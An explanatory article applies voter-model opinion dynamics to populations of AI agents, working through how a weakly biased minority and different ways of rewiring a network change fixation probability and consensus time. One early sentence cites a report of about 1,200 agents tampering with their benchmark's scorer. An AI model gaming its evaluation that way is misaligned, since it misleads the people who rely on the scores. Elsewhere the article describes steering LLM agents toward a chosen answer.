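# Does a committed subgroup's internal connectivity decide whether a population of AI agents adopts its answer?

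## The question, and the voter model used to ask it

Opinion dynamics is the study of how answers, beliefs and habits spread through a group whose members influence one another. Most of its models come from mathematics and statistical physics, and they describe people crudely. Each person holds one of a few opinions and revises it by a fixed rule after meeting someone else. Researchers now apply the same models to populations of AI agents, which read each other's messages and revise their answers in response.

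Suppose 1,000 AI agents exchange answers to a yes/no question over a network. Someone has pushed 100 of them toward "yes", and the other 900 have no preference. Running this population many times, each time until every agent gives the same answer, shows how often they all end on "yes" and how long agreement takes.

The next question is whether the two numbers change when the same 100 agents, given the same push, have more links among themselves and only who talks to whom is different. The direction of any change isn't obvious. A pushed agent that mostly hears other pushed agents will rarely hear a "no", so it is hard to persuade. But a link between two pushed agents can't persuade anyone else. Czaplicka, Charalambous and colleagues (2022), in *Biased-voter model*, simulated populations of this size with this share of pushed members. They concluded that such a group's persuasiveness depends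 on how well its members connect with one another, compared with how well the other agents connect among themselves.

Agent populations on this scale exist. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) cites about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026 while they tampered with the scorer of the benchmark they were working on. It also cites Moltbook, a social platform for agents only, where hundreds of thousands of agents form communities with a steep hierarchy. Neither case is a yes/no vote, but the voter model reduces such populations to a single process, in which one agent adopts another's answer.

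### The network and the rule

A network here is a set of agents and the links between pairs of them. Linked agents are neighbours, and an agent's degree is its number of links. In a complete network, every agent is linked to every other.

The pushed agents form the committed subgroup. A link between two members is an internal link, and a link between a member and a non-member is a cross link. Internal links are scarce unless somebody adds them on purpose. If a member of the 100 has ten links placed at random, about one leads to a fellow member and nine lead outside. An active link joins two agents that currently disagree, so a link can become active or inactive as answers change, but an internal link stays internal.

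In the voter model, as Redner (2018) describes it in *Reality Inspired Voter Models*, a randomly chosen agent adopts the answer of one random neighbour, and this repeats until everyone agrees. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, trace the model to Clifford and Sudbury, who devised it to describe competition between species. The name "voter model" came later.

Consensus is the state in which every agent gives the same answer. The population then stays there, because no agent has a different answer to copy. On a finite network in which every agent can reach every other through some chain of links, consensus is certain eventually, as Avena, Capannoli and colleagues (2025) note in *Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks*. The remaining questions are which answer wins and when. The fixation probability is the probability that the population ends in consensus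 on the preferred answer, here "yes". (The term comes from biology; physicists often write "exit probability".) The consensus time is the average time to reach consensus on either answer, measured in sweeps. A sweep is N updates in a population of N agents, so each agent gets one turn per sweep on average.

The agents take their turns one at a time. If they all copied at the same moment, two linked agents that disagreed and had no other neighbours would swap answers forever.

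A network of five agents, A, B, C, D and E, illustrates the rule. Its links are A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D and D–E. A and B are the committed subgroup and start on "yes", while the other three start on "no". A–B is an internal link. A–C and B–C are cross links, and they are the only active links at the start.

The first draw is E. Its only neighbour, D, also answers "no", so E doesn't change. The second draw is C, which has three neighbours, two of them on "yes", so it switches with probability two thirds. In this example, it picks A and switches. This makes both cross links inactive and C–D active. The third draw is D, which could pick C and switch, but it picks E and stays on "no". The fourth draw is C again, which picks D and switches back to "no". The fifth draw is A, which picks B and stays on "yes". Had A picked C instead, the subgroup would have lost a member to "no". These five updates make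 up one sweep, after which every agent has the answer it started with.

### The baseline without a push

Such wandering is typical. If ρ is the share of agents on "yes" in a complete network, an update raises ρ when the agent drawn is on "no" (probability 1−ρ) and picks a "yes" neighbour (probability ρ). An update lowers ρ when the agent drawn is on "yes" and picks a "no" neighbour. Both outcomes have probability ρ(1−ρ), so ρ is as likely to rise as to fall, whatever its current value.

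On a complete network, the share of agents on "yes", averaged over many runs, stays at its starting value ρ. Every run ends with a share of either one or zero, so the average can stay at ρ only if a fraction ρ of the runs end on "yes". The fixation probability, which is the chance of consensus on an answer, therefore equals that answer's starting share.

In the example of 1,000 agents, suppose the 100 start on "yes" and the 900 on "no", and the 100 otherwise behave like everyone else. The population ends on "yes" in one run out of ten. If all 1,000 agents instead toss a coin for their first answer, it ends on "yes" in one run out of two. On this network, the fixation probability of "yes" equals the share of agents that start on it, so a push toward "yes" has affected the outcome only if the fixation probability exceeds that share.

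For the time, Sood, Antal and Redner (2007), in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, derive, for a large complete network,

T(ρ) = N [(1−ρ) ln(1/(1−ρ)) + ρ ln(1/ρ)].

Because of the factor N in front, twice as many agents need twice as many sweeps. Each successful update moves the share by only 1/N, and without drift the share needs on the order of N² such steps to get from the middle to an end, which is on the order of N sweeps. From an even start, the formula gives N ln 2, or about 693 sweeps for 1,000 agents. If 100 of them start on "yes", it gives about 325.

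That second figure averages over runs of very different lengths. Sood and colleagues also give separate times for the two outcomes. With 100 of 1,000 starting on "yes", runs that end on "no" take about 256 sweeps, and runs that end on "yes" take about 948. A push that makes "yes" win more often could therefore lengthen the average time by producing more of the long runs, or shorten it by making the number on "yes" rise steadily instead of wandering. Both how often "yes" wins and how long the runs take need to be reported, because neither can be inferred from the other.

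Consensus time is not proportional to N on every network either. Redner's review gives a consensus time that grows as N² for agents in a line and as N ln N on a flat grid, where answers form patches that wear away slowly at the edges. The complete network is a fair benchmark for networks with many long-range links.

### Why well-linked agents count for more

The rule "chance equals starting share" holds when the network is even, meaning every agent has the same degree. It fails on uneven networks, as the five agents above show. At the start, with A and B on "yes", the next update turns a "no" into a "yes" with probability 2/15, because this happens only if C is drawn (one chance in five) and picks A or B (two in three). The update turns a "yes" into a "no" with probability 3/15, because this happens only if A or B is drawn (two in five) and picks C (one in two). The expected number of agents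 on "yes" therefore falls, although no agent prefers "no".

If each agent is weighted by its degree, C counts as three because it has three links, and A and B count as two each. The expected gain for "yes" is then 3 × 2/15, which equals the expected loss of 2 × 3/15.

The cancellation is general. In a given update, an agent of degree k on an active link copies along that link with probability 1/N times 1/k, because it must be drawn from the N agents and then pick this neighbour out of k. If it copies, a weight of k changes sides, so the k cancels and the expected transfer is 1/N. The expected transfer from the agent at the other end is the same size in the opposite direction, so the two balance exactly. The degree-weighted share of "yes" is the sum of the degrees of all "yes" agents divided by the sum of the degrees of all agents. Since the transfers balance on every active link, this share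 has no drift on any network. By the same argument as before, the fixation probability equals the share's starting value.

In the five-agent network, the degrees add up to ten. Everyone ends on "yes" with probability 3/10 if C alone starts on "yes", and with probability 1/10 if E alone does. If only the number of agents starting on "yes" mattered, both probabilities would be 1/5. Intuitively, every agent gets the same number of turns to copy, but an agent with many neighbours is copied more often.

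The effect can be very large. Sood and colleagues consider a star, in which one hub has a link to every other agent and the others have links only to the hub. If the hub starts on "yes" and all the rest on "no", "yes" wins half the time, however many agents there are. Sood and Redner's earlier paper, *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs*, has an example closer to the question here, with two groups in which each agent has links to everyone in the other group and to nobody in its own. If one group starts on "yes" and the other on "no", each answer wins half the time, whatever the sizes of the groups. With groups of 100 and 900, the smaller group wins five runs in ten, compared with one in ten on a complete network, even though it has no internal links. Each of its members has 900 links and each member of the larger group has 100, so the two groups carry equal weight.

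In the unbiased model, an agent's weight depends on how many links it has, not on where they lead. Adding internal links to a subgroup raises its members' degrees, which would help the subgroup even if the links led elsewhere. Any claim that internal links are special has to account for this effect of degree.

Uneven degrees shorten the consensus time as well. If the degrees of neighbouring agents are unrelated, N in the time formula gives way to what Redner calls an effective population size, N times the square of the average degree divided by the average of the squared degrees. Suppose half of 1,000 agents have 2 links and half have 18. The average degree is 10, the average squared degree is 164, and the population reaches consensus about as fast as an even one of 610. (The weighted share also replaces ρ.)

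These results depend on the order of events in an update. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists two alternatives to the rule above: the drawn agent can impose its answer on a random neighbour, or a link can be drawn and one end copies the other. On an even network the three versions behave alike. On an uneven one, drawing links gives every agent equal weight, while imposing answers weights each agent in proportion to one over its degree. When answers are imposed, Sood and colleagues find, the lone "yes" hub of a large star has a chance of winning on the order of 1/N² instead of one half. For software agents, the order is a design choice. An agent that consults one contact before answering resembles the voter model, and an agent that sends its answer to one contact, who then adopts it, resembles the version in which answers are imposed.

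### Biased agents, zealots and steered agents

"Pushed toward yes" can mean several things, and the results depend on which is meant. In the definition used by Czaplicka and colleagues, a biased agent copies its preferred answer more readily but can still copy the other one. An unbiased agent that has picked a disagreeing neighbour copies that neighbour with probability 1/2. A biased agent copies a "yes" with probability (1+v)/2 and a "no" with probability (1−v)/2, where v is the bias strength, between 0 and 1. These probabilities are the same whether or not the neighbour is biased. Some of their simulations use v = 0.01, which gives probabilities of 0.505 for "yes" and 0.495 for "no". The biased fraction γ is the share of the population that is biased, here 0.1. Because even an unbiased agent copies only half the time in this version, all times are twice as long as under the standard rule.

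A zealot always gives the same answer, whatever it hears. A biased agent with v set to 1 is not quite a zealot, because if it starts on "no", it must still meet a "yes" before it can settle on "yes". If all the zealots say "yes", consensus on "no" is impossible, and on a connected network the only open question is how long consensus on "yes" takes.

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text to produce more text. An LLM agent is an LLM placed in a loop where it receives messages and its output counts as its action. A steered agent is an LLM agent that someone has pushed toward one answer. An operator can do this by writing the answer into the agent's prompt, by training the model further, or by activation steering, which *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) describes as manipulating a network's internal activations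 while its weights stay fixed. The strength of activation steering can be adjusted, but only within a limited range. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) steered agents away from agreeing with whatever they had just read, and settled for a moderate strength because strong settings made the model's text brittle and contrarian.

"Steered" describes what the operator did to an agent, whereas "biased" and "zealot" describe how the agent then behaves. A steered agent may be either. It may also not copy single neighbours at all, since De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that most of the models they tested tend to follow the majority.

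Papers use these terms inconsistently, so only an agent's update rule reliably shows which kind it is. "Committed" is used for all three kinds. Passaro and colleagues apply it to agents that never update in simulated LLM populations, while Redner writes of levels of commitment in voters who give up an opinion after hearing the opposite one twice. According to Starnini and colleagues, "zealot" first meant an agent that favoured one opinion and could return to it unprompted, and only later one that never changes its opinion. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) uses "biased" for LLM agents with permanently fixed extreme stances, which are zealots in the sense defined above.

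The critical mass is defined for a different starting point, in which everyone outside the subgroup already agrees on the opposite answer. It is the smallest committed share that overturns that answer. Because chance affects the outcome, Passaro and colleagues take the smallest share at which the population flips in at least half of 200 runs.

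## A biased minority in a network wired at random

Measuring the effect of links among the biased agents requires knowing what the same agents achieve when nobody has arranged the links. Czaplicka and colleagues calculate this for a complete network, and then for a random one in which every pair of agents, biased or not, has the same chance of being linked.

### A slightly loaded coin

As before, the chance that an update on a complete network matches an agent on "no" with a neighbour on "yes" is ρ(1−ρ), where ρ is the share on "yes". The agent must then copy. It is unbiased with probability 1−γ and copies with probability 1/2, or it is biased with probability γ and copies with probability (1+v)/2. The average of the two is (1+γv)/2. The same reasoning for a switch to "no" gives (1−γv)/2, so that in a single update

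probability that ρ rises = ρ(1−ρ)(1+γv)/2,

probability that ρ falls = ρ(1−ρ)(1−γv)/2.

The factor ρ(1−ρ) is the same in both lines, so it affects how often answers change but not the direction. Whatever the current share, a change goes toward "yes" with probability (1+γv)/2, which is 0.5005 when 10% of the agents are biased and v = 0.01. The number of agents answering "yes" therefore changes like the money of a gambler who wins or loses one dollar on each toss of a very slightly loaded coin and stops at zero or N dollars.

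The gambler's chances follow from a short calculation. Let P(n) be the fixation probability with n agents on "yes". After the next change there are either n+1 or n−1, so

P(n) = (1+γv)/2 · P(n+1) + (1−γv)/2 · P(n−1).

Rearranged, this gives P(n+1) − P(n) = a [P(n) − P(n−1)], with a = (1−γv)/(1+γv). Each extra agent on "yes" therefore adds a times as much to the fixation probability as the one before it. Adding up the series, and using the fact that P(N) must be 1, gives P(n) = (1−aⁿ)/(1−aᴺ). When γv is small, a is very nearly e^(−2γv), and for a starting share s the result becomes

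P(s) = (1 − e^(−βs)) / (1 − e^(−β)), with β = 2γvN.

For 1,000 agents, γ = 0.1 and v = 0.01, β is 2. If half the agents start with "yes", it wins with probability 0.73, compared with 0.50 without the bias. If 10% start with "yes", it wins with probability 0.21, compared with 0.10. Simulations by Czaplicka and colleagues on a complete network agree with the formula.

That is a large effect for such a small bias. Nine agents in ten have no preference, and the others depart from neutral behaviour in about one copying decision in 200. But the bias accumulates over many changes of answer. Without bias, a run from an even split takes 250,000 changes on average to reach consensus. A bias that gives "yes" a net gain of one agent per thousand changes would add 250 agents over 250,000 changes, which is half the distance from an even split to consensus.

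### The number of biased agents, not their share

The biased fraction and the bias strength enter the formula only as a product. A hundred agents with v = 0.01 have the same effect as ten agents with v = 0.1, or as all 1,000 agents with v = 0.001. An operator with a fixed total amount of bias to distribute would gain nothing on a complete network by concentrating it in a few agents or spreading it across many, at least while v stays small.

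γN is the number of biased agents, so β is twice that number times v, whatever the size of the population. From an even start, 100 biased agents with v = 0.01 bring "yes" to 0.73 among 1,000 agents and also among a million, though the larger population takes about a thousand times as many sweeps to get there.

A different kind of bias leads to the same curve. In *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks*, Redner (2017) gives one answer a "fitness" advantage, so that agents holding it update less often. When the advantage is weak, exactly the same formula applies. The biased minority in the example has the same effect as giving "yes" a fitness advantage of 0.002 throughout the population.

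Biased agents are slightly more likely than others to be on "yes" at any moment, but the derivation assumes they are equally likely. With v = 0.01 and an even split, about 50.5% of them are on "yes", so the error is negligible. The error grows with v, so the formula is not suited to values of v near 1.

The assumption also fails at the start if the 100 agents who begin on "yes" are exactly the 100 biased ones. On a complete network this hardly matters, and the 0.21 still holds. Every agent hears every other, so the unevenness fades within a few sweeps, and the extra drift it causes in that time amounts to less than one agent.

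### From linear to logarithmic time

Without bias, consensus from an even start takes N ln 4 sweeps under these copying rules, or 1,386 for 1,000 agents. With bias, and for large β, Czaplicka and colleagues obtain

T ≈ (ln β + 0.577) / (γv),

which for very large populations approaches ln(N)/(γv). Doubling a large biased population, with the same share of biased agents, adds a fixed number of sweeps instead of doubling the time.

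*Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents* (Mukhopadhyay, Mazumdar and Roy, 2020) contains a proof that gives the clearest explanation. If k is the number of agents on "yes", the total time of a run is the sum, over all values of k, of the number of visits to that value times the average wait there. In the present model, the average wait for the next change is 1/k + 1/(N−k) sweeps, which is long when k is near 0 or N because few pairs disagree.

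Without bias, in a run from an even start, the count visits each value k below the middle k times on average. Multiplying by the wait per visit gives between one and two sweeps at each value, and the same holds above the middle. There are about N values, so the total time is proportional to N. With bias, the count drifts upward and seldom comes back, and the average number of visits to any value cannot exceed 1/(γv), however large the population. The total time is therefore at most that cap times the sum of the waits, which has the form 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N and grows only as ln N.

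The cap also shows when bias fails to save time. In the running example it is 1,000 visits. An unbiased population of 1,000 visits the middle value only 500 times, so the cap barely matters. In an unbiased population of 100,000 the figure would be 50,000, and the cap removes nearly all of it. The exact formulas give these values when 10% of the agents are biased with v = 0.01, with all times counted from an even start:

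| Agents | β | "Yes" wins, even start | "Yes" wins, 10% start | Sweeps with bias | Sweeps without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 139 | 139 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 1,290 | 1,390 |
| 10,000 | 20 | over 0.999 | 0.86 | 3,720 | 13,900 |
| 100,000 | 200 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 5,890 | 138,600 |

At 1,000 agents, the push changes the winner in many runs but cuts the average time by only 7%. The effect on time is small because, from an even split, an equal push toward "no" would give the same average time, with only the labels swapped. For a weak push, the change in time is therefore roughly proportional to the square of the push, while the change in fixation probability is roughly proportional to the push itself.

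From a 10% start, the same push lengthens the average run from about 650 sweeps to 750, because runs that end on "yes" take much longer than those that end on "no" and are now twice as common. Within each group, runs get shorter, from about 1,900 sweeps to 1,790 for "yes" and from about 510 to 475 for "no".

For the running example, the shorthand ln(N)/(γv) gives 6,900 sweeps, which cannot be right because it is five times the unbiased figure. The shorthand drops a term, ln(2γv), that doesn't depend on N but is large when the bias is weak. The fuller expression gives 1,270 sweeps, close to the exact 1,290, although it isn't guaranteed to be accurate when β is this small. The shorthand does give the correct growth once β is large, when ten times as many agents add about 2,300 sweeps.

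### How general the logarithm is

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove their theorem for a complete network in which every agent is biased. An agent on "no" carries out an update with probability q₀, and an agent on "yes" with a smaller probability q₁. For any fixed starting share strictly between zero and one, the average consensus time lies between two constant multiples of ln N. Their model has no neutral majority, but only the product γv matters on a complete network, so a 10% minority with v = 0.01 produces the same up and down rates as a fully biased population with q₀ − q₁ = 0.001. The theorem therefore applies to a biased minority to the extent that the independence assumption holds.

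Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also estimate the time by replacing the random process with a smooth curve. The share x on "yes" then grows at the rate (q₀−q₁)x(1−x), and the time from an even split until all but one agent agree is ln(N−1)/(q₀−q₁). With q₀ − q₁ = γv, this is the same as the shorthand. The estimate fits their simulations well, but those used q₀ = 1 and q₁ = 0.5, a difference 500 times larger than in the example above. With a weak bias, the curve overestimates the time because it leaves out chance, which can eliminate the last few hundred agents on "no" well before the drift alone would. They note that no general theory justifies such estimates.

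The change from linear to logarithmic growth does not depend on the details of the copying rule. In *On a Voter Model with Context-Dependent Opinion Adoption*, Becchetti, Bonifaci and colleagues (2024) prove a logarithmic bound for a complete network where the chance of copying depends on both the old and the new answer. Two variants of the q-voter model, in which an agent consults q others instead of one, behave similarly. In *Ordering-disordering dynamics of the q-voter model under random external bias* (2025), consensus time is logarithmic with a bias from outside the population and linear without it. The simulations in *Social Influence and Consensus Building* (2024) show the same change as soon as the bias parameter moves from its neutral value.

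When bias is strong and the population is large, the formula still gives "no" some chance of winning, but one too small to observe in experiments. Czaplicka and colleagues find that in a batch of Q simulated runs from an even start, consensus on "no" stops appearing once γvN exceeds roughly 1.3 ln Q, which is about 9 for 1,000 runs. If "yes" wins all 1,000 runs, that is evidence of a strong bias, but it doesn't show that "no" can't win.

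### What sparse links change

Few real populations are complete networks. Czaplicka and colleagues also use random networks, known as Erdős–Rényi networks, in which the number of links varies from agent to agent and averages μ. These differ from complete networks in two ways, which affect different results.

One is the unevenness, which reduces the effective population size here as it does without bias. The steady drift from the bias depends on the average degree, so it is no weaker than before. The random wandering depends on the average squared degree, so luck counts for more relative to the bias. In these networks the average squared degree is μ² + μ, which makes the effective population size

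Nμ/(μ+1).

Replacing N with this value in β gives the fixation probability. With μ = 5, 1,000 agents count as 833, and β falls from 2 to 1.67. The fixation probability then falls from 0.73 to 0.70 from an even start, and from 0.21 to 0.19 from a 10% start. With μ = 10, the even-start probability is 0.71. The simulations match these predictions closely, so cutting each agent's contacts from 999 to about five only slightly reduces the biased minority's chance of fixation.

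Uneven degrees, rather than sparse links, reduce the minority's chance of converting a randomly wired network. Becchetti and colleagues prove that if all agents share the same bias, the fixation probability on any connected network where everyone has the same degree is exactly that of the complete network. On such a network, each active link is equally likely to be used, and each favours "yes" by the same ratio. The odds that a change favours "yes" are therefore the same as in the complete network, though changes happen less often. Uneven degrees break this equivalence and, as in the unbiased case, make the starting position matter. Sood and colleagues find that a single agent on "yes" still converts a biased population with a probability proportional to its degree.

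Sparseness lengthens the time to consensus. In a sparse network, neighbours agree more often than two agents picked at random, so more turns are wasted on inactive links, which join agents that already agree. In an evenly split population with μ = 5, about 37.5% of links are active, compared with 50% on a complete network. This slows the process by a factor of (μ−1)/(μ−2), or 4/3, which outweighs the time saved by the smaller effective population. The formula of Czaplicka and colleagues then gives about 1,470 sweeps for the running example, against 1,290 on the complete network.

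### What the formula leaves out

This result depends on the other 900 agents being neutral. Llabrés, San Miguel and Toral (2026), in *Partisan voter model on complex networks*, keep the same copying probabilities but let half the population prefer each answer. In a large population, each answer then keeps about half the agents for a very long time, until a rare fluctuation lets one side win. This requires a strong enough bias, because the pull back to an even split is proportional to the square of the bias. By their equations, a bias of 0.01 would be far too weak to keep 1,000 agents evenly split. Their simulations of 10,000 agents include much stronger biases, such as 0.5.

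β combines the number of biased agents and the strength of their bias, but it also leaves out where they sit in the network, which is the more important omission here. Their positions average out on a network wired without regard to bias, but not when somebody chooses them. *Maximizing the Probability of Fixation in the Positional Voter Model* (Petsinis, Pavlogiannis and Karras, 2022) studies a related model in which a new answer starts with one random agent and a planner decides which agents to bias toward it. On a ring, a weak bias works best on agents who sit next to one another, and a strong one on agents spaced apart. On general networks, finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Czaplicka and colleagues instead keep the same biased agents and move the links.

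## Two ways of rewiring the biased minority

The random network of 1,000 agents with an average degree of 5 has 2,500 links. Czaplicka and colleagues keep that total fixed and change only which agents the links join, so each link added within the biased minority must replace one elsewhere. They compare replacing links between biased and unbiased agents with replacing links among the unbiased agents, and the results differ.

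Earlier work cited by Czaplicka and colleagues gave some reason to expect internal links to help the minority. In an unbiased model whose agents tend to follow the majority, a small group could win over a larger one if it had more or stronger internal links. The agents in Czaplicka and colleagues' model copy one neighbour at a time, and only a slight bias sets the minority apart, so the earlier result might not apply to them.

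### Counting the links

In the random network, a biased agent has on average 0.5 links to other biased agents and 4.5 links to unbiased ones. An unbiased agent has the same averages, 0.5 links to biased agents and 4.5 to unbiased ones. Over the whole population, this makes 25 internal links in the biased group, 450 cross links and 2,025 links among the unbiased agents. (There are 25 internal links and not 50 because each one belongs to two members.)

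Czaplicka and colleagues describe a rewired network by dividing the average number of links a biased agent has with other biased agents by the average number an unbiased agent has with other unbiased agents. In the random network this ratio is 0.5/4.5, or 0.11. A higher ratio means that the biased agents are better connected among themselves, relative to the unbiased agents.

The network has three link counts, but the fixed total and the ratio set only two conditions on them. Model I and Model II each add a third.

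Model I raises the ratio while keeping the average degree of both groups at 5. It removes two cross links at a time, then joins their two biased agents with an internal link and their two unbiased agents with another link. At a ratio of 0.5, it has replaced about 185 of the 450 cross links this way. A biased agent then has, on average, about 2.35 internal links, up from 0.5, and about 2.65 cross links, down from 4.5.

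Model II keeps the number of cross links at 450. To raise the ratio, it replaces links between unbiased agents with links between biased agents. Reaching a ratio of 1 takes 180 replacements. Internal links per biased agent rise to 4.1 while cross links stay at 4.5, so a biased agent's average degree rises from 5 to 8.6. The unbiased agents' average degree falls only from 5 to 4.6, because there are nine times as many of them.

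The formulas of Czaplicka and colleagues give these averages, rounded:

| Network | Ratio | Internal links | Cross links | Links among unbiased agents | Internal links per biased agent | Degree, biased | Degree, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.11 | 25 | 450 | 2,025 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Model I | 0.5 | 118 | 265 | 2,118 | 2.35 | 5 | 5 |
| Model II | 0.5 | 108 | 450 | 1,942 | 2.16 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
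| Model II | 1 | 205 | 450 | 1,845 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 4.6 |

At the same ratio of 0.5, Model I gives the minority slightly more internal links than Model II does.

Model I can't reach a ratio of 1, because that would leave no cross links and split the population in two. Model II doesn't have this limit. Neither model can go far below 0.11, because the biased group has only 25 internal links to remove.

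Czaplicka and colleagues build each network from scratch, linking each pair of agents with a probability that depends on how many of the two are biased. In the random network that probability is 0.005 for all pairs. In Model II at a ratio of 1, it is 0.041 for two biased agents, about 0.0046 for two unbiased agents, and still 0.005 for a mixed pair. Links within each group are still random, and the researchers don't choose particular agents as hubs. They discard any network that has disconnected parts.

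### Only one of the rewirings works

All simulations use 100 biased agents with v = 0.01 and start from an even split. Each data point is the average of 1,000 runs. The benchmark is the random network, which has a fixation probability of 0.70 and a consensus time of about 1,470 sweeps.

Raising the ratio above 0.11 through Model II significantly increases the fixation probability and significantly shortens the consensus time, which keeps falling as the ratio rises. The average time for runs that end on "yes" changes in much the same way. Lowering the ratio below 0.11 reduces the fixation probability. It also seems to lengthen the consensus time slightly, but the statistical errors are too large to be sure.

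Model I has no significant effect on either number, whether the ratio goes up or down.

Model I had no significant effect, but these simulations could have missed a small one. With 1,000 runs, chance alone can shift an estimated probability near 0.70 by about three percentage points and an average consensus time by roughly 5%. At a ratio of 0.5, though, Model I gives the minority nearly five times as many internal links as the random network does, so if internal links had a strong effect by themselves, it should have been visible in the results.

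The simulations cover only one biased fraction, bias strength and average degree, though Czaplicka and colleagues consider the results representative. The even start may matter more than these choices, because it puts about half of the biased agents on "no". If all 100 biased agents began on "yes" and everyone else on "no", every internal link would start inactive and every cross link active, and the rewiring would affect the run from its first update.

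### A compact group and a loose majority

Czaplicka and colleagues attribute the difference to each group's ratio of inside to outside links. They call a group closed if its ratio is higher than in the random network, and open if it is lower. When the ratio rises above 0.11, Model I closes both groups, whereas Model II closes the minority and opens the majority. In their account, a closed biased minority leans toward "yes" for long periods and an open majority is too weak to reverse this, so the minority gradually shifts the majority toward "yes".

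Any such explanation has to account for Model I, which also makes the minority compact. A biased agent picks one neighbour at random, so one measure of compactness is how often that neighbour is also in the minority. This happens 10% of the time in the random network, 47% in Model I at a ratio of 0.5, and 48% in Model II at a ratio of 1. The minorities in the two models are almost equally compact by this measure, but only Model II improves on the random network.

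The main result on a poster by Czaplicka and colleagues about the same work is that consensus is faster when the biased community is better connected. This is true of Model II, but not of Model I if "better connected" refers to internal links. The paper's wording is more careful because it includes the condition that the unbiased agents have fewer links among themselves.

Looser connections within the majority would then have to make the difference, but they loosen only slightly. In Model II at a ratio of 1, an unbiased agent has 4.1 links to other unbiased agents instead of 4.5. It still picks an unbiased neighbour 89% of the time, compared with 90% in the random network and 94% in Model I at a ratio of 0.5.

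A compact group may also fail to keep its lean. Suppose the 100 biased agents formed a complete network of their own, with no cross links. Since β doesn't depend on the number of neutral agents, the isolated group would do no better from an even start than the same 100 agents in a complete network of 1,000, and would settle on "no" in 27% of runs. With v at only 0.01, the group leans toward "yes" on average over many runs but may well agree on "no" in any single run.

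Czaplicka and colleagues' account is for now an interpretation of the outcomes. They don't report how the biased group's own answers change over time in the rewired networks, which would test it directly. Their account also leaves out the other obvious difference between the two rewirings. Biased agents in Model II have more links in total, and agents with more links have more influence in the voter model even without any bias.

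### When cross links run short

Model I doesn't even slow consensus, which may seem odd because at a ratio of 0.5 it has removed 41% of the links through which the two groups can influence each other. Several studies of the unbiased voter model help explain this by examining how the number of cross links affects consensus time in a population of two densely linked groups.

In the simplest version, each group is a clique, meaning every member is linked to every other, and random cross links join the two cliques. Sood and colleagues used this network to show that the number of cross links strongly affects how a population reaches consensus. In *Voter model on the two-clique graph*, Masuda (2014) worked out how the time to consensus depends on that number when the cliques are equal in size and each starts evenly split.

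Masuda finds that when agents have about one cross link each or more, the consensus time is practically the same as on a complete network of the same total size. With fewer cross links, the time grows in inverse proportion to their number. With only a handful in the whole population, it grows as the square of the number of agents, as it does for agents in a line. Even with a single cross link, no two agents are more than three steps apart, so distance doesn't explain the slowdown.

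The reason is that a single agent that switches answers rarely converts its clique. Take two cliques of 500 agents, one all "yes" and the other all "no", with a single cross link between them. At first, only the two agents at its ends can change their answers. Each takes one turn per sweep on average and picks the cross link about once in 500 turns, so one of them switches about every 250 sweeps. That agent is then alone among 499 that still hold the old answer. The chance that its new answer spreads to the whole clique equals its starting share, 1/500. Otherwise the clique soon returns to its old answer and the wait begins again. On average, consensus takes 500 attempts at 250 sweeps each, or 125,000 sweeps, compared with 693 on a complete network.

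If each clique starts evenly split instead, both settle on the same answer by chance before the cross link matters in about half the runs, and these runs finish quickly. In the other half, the cliques get stuck in disagreement, so the average describes neither kind of run well.

Masuda's own derivation traces the answers backwards in time. Each agent got its current answer from a neighbour, which got it from another neighbour, and so on. Each trail moves through the network at random, and two trails merge when they reach the same agent. Once all the trails have merged, every answer comes from the same agent, so all agents agree. The last two trails to merge usually determine how long this takes. If they are in different cliques, one must follow a cross link before they can meet, which takes long only if cross links are very rare.

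*Modularity, asymmetry, and polarization shape consensus speed in the voter model*, by Yerlanov, Kilpatrick and Rodríguez (2026), separates the process into two stages. Under their slightly different rule, they draw a pair of agents from the same group or from different groups, and if the two disagree, each independently switches with some probability. In the first stage, the shares of "yes" in the two groups move toward each other. In the second, both shares drift together until one answer wins. Cross-group contact affects the speed of the first stage, but for large groups of equal size it does not appear in the equation for the second.

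The first stage is usually much shorter than the second. One time unit gives each agent one interaction on average. With a switching probability of one half and groups of equal size, the gap between the groups shrinks to about a third of its size in 2 units if interactions within and across groups are equally likely. This takes 10 units if interactions within groups are nine times as likely as those across groups, and 100 units if they are 99 times as likely. Consensus among 1,000 agents takes about 2,500 units, so the first stage adds much to the total only when the groups are almost cut off from each other.

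### When there are too many cross links

Masuda concluded that splitting a population into communities has a fairly limited effect on consensus time. In *Voter model on networks partitioned into two cliques of arbitrary sizes*, Gastner and Ishida (2019) disagreed, because that conclusion rested mainly on groups of equal size. They studied unequal cliques that start in complete disagreement, and ran 2,000 simulations for each number of cross links. In one case, the cliques had 900 and 100 agents, the same proportions as the biased population here, although none of their agents was biased.

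With very few cross links, the argument about lone converts still applies, but the small clique is much easier to overturn. An agent in the clique of 100 picks a given cross link about once in 100 turns, and if it switches, it has one chance in 100 of converting its clique. For each cross link, the small clique therefore falls at a rate of about 1 in 10,000 per sweep. The same calculation for the clique of 900 gives 1 in 810,000. The two rates add up to one conversion in about 9,900 sweeps, and X cross links divide that time by X. In general, if the cliques hold shares a and b of the N agents,

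T = a²b²/(a² + b²) · N²/X,

as long as X is much smaller than N. Doubling the number of cross links then halves the time.

As cross links are added, the time to consensus falls to a minimum and then rises. In Physics World's *Voter model examines how opinions spread between social networks*, Gastner says that the two of them had expected every further link to shorten the time as well. For the cliques of 900 and 100, their formula puts the minimum at about 2,000 of the 90,000 possible cross links. Consensus then takes an average of roughly 80 sweeps, compared with 325 on the complete network, which has all 90,000.

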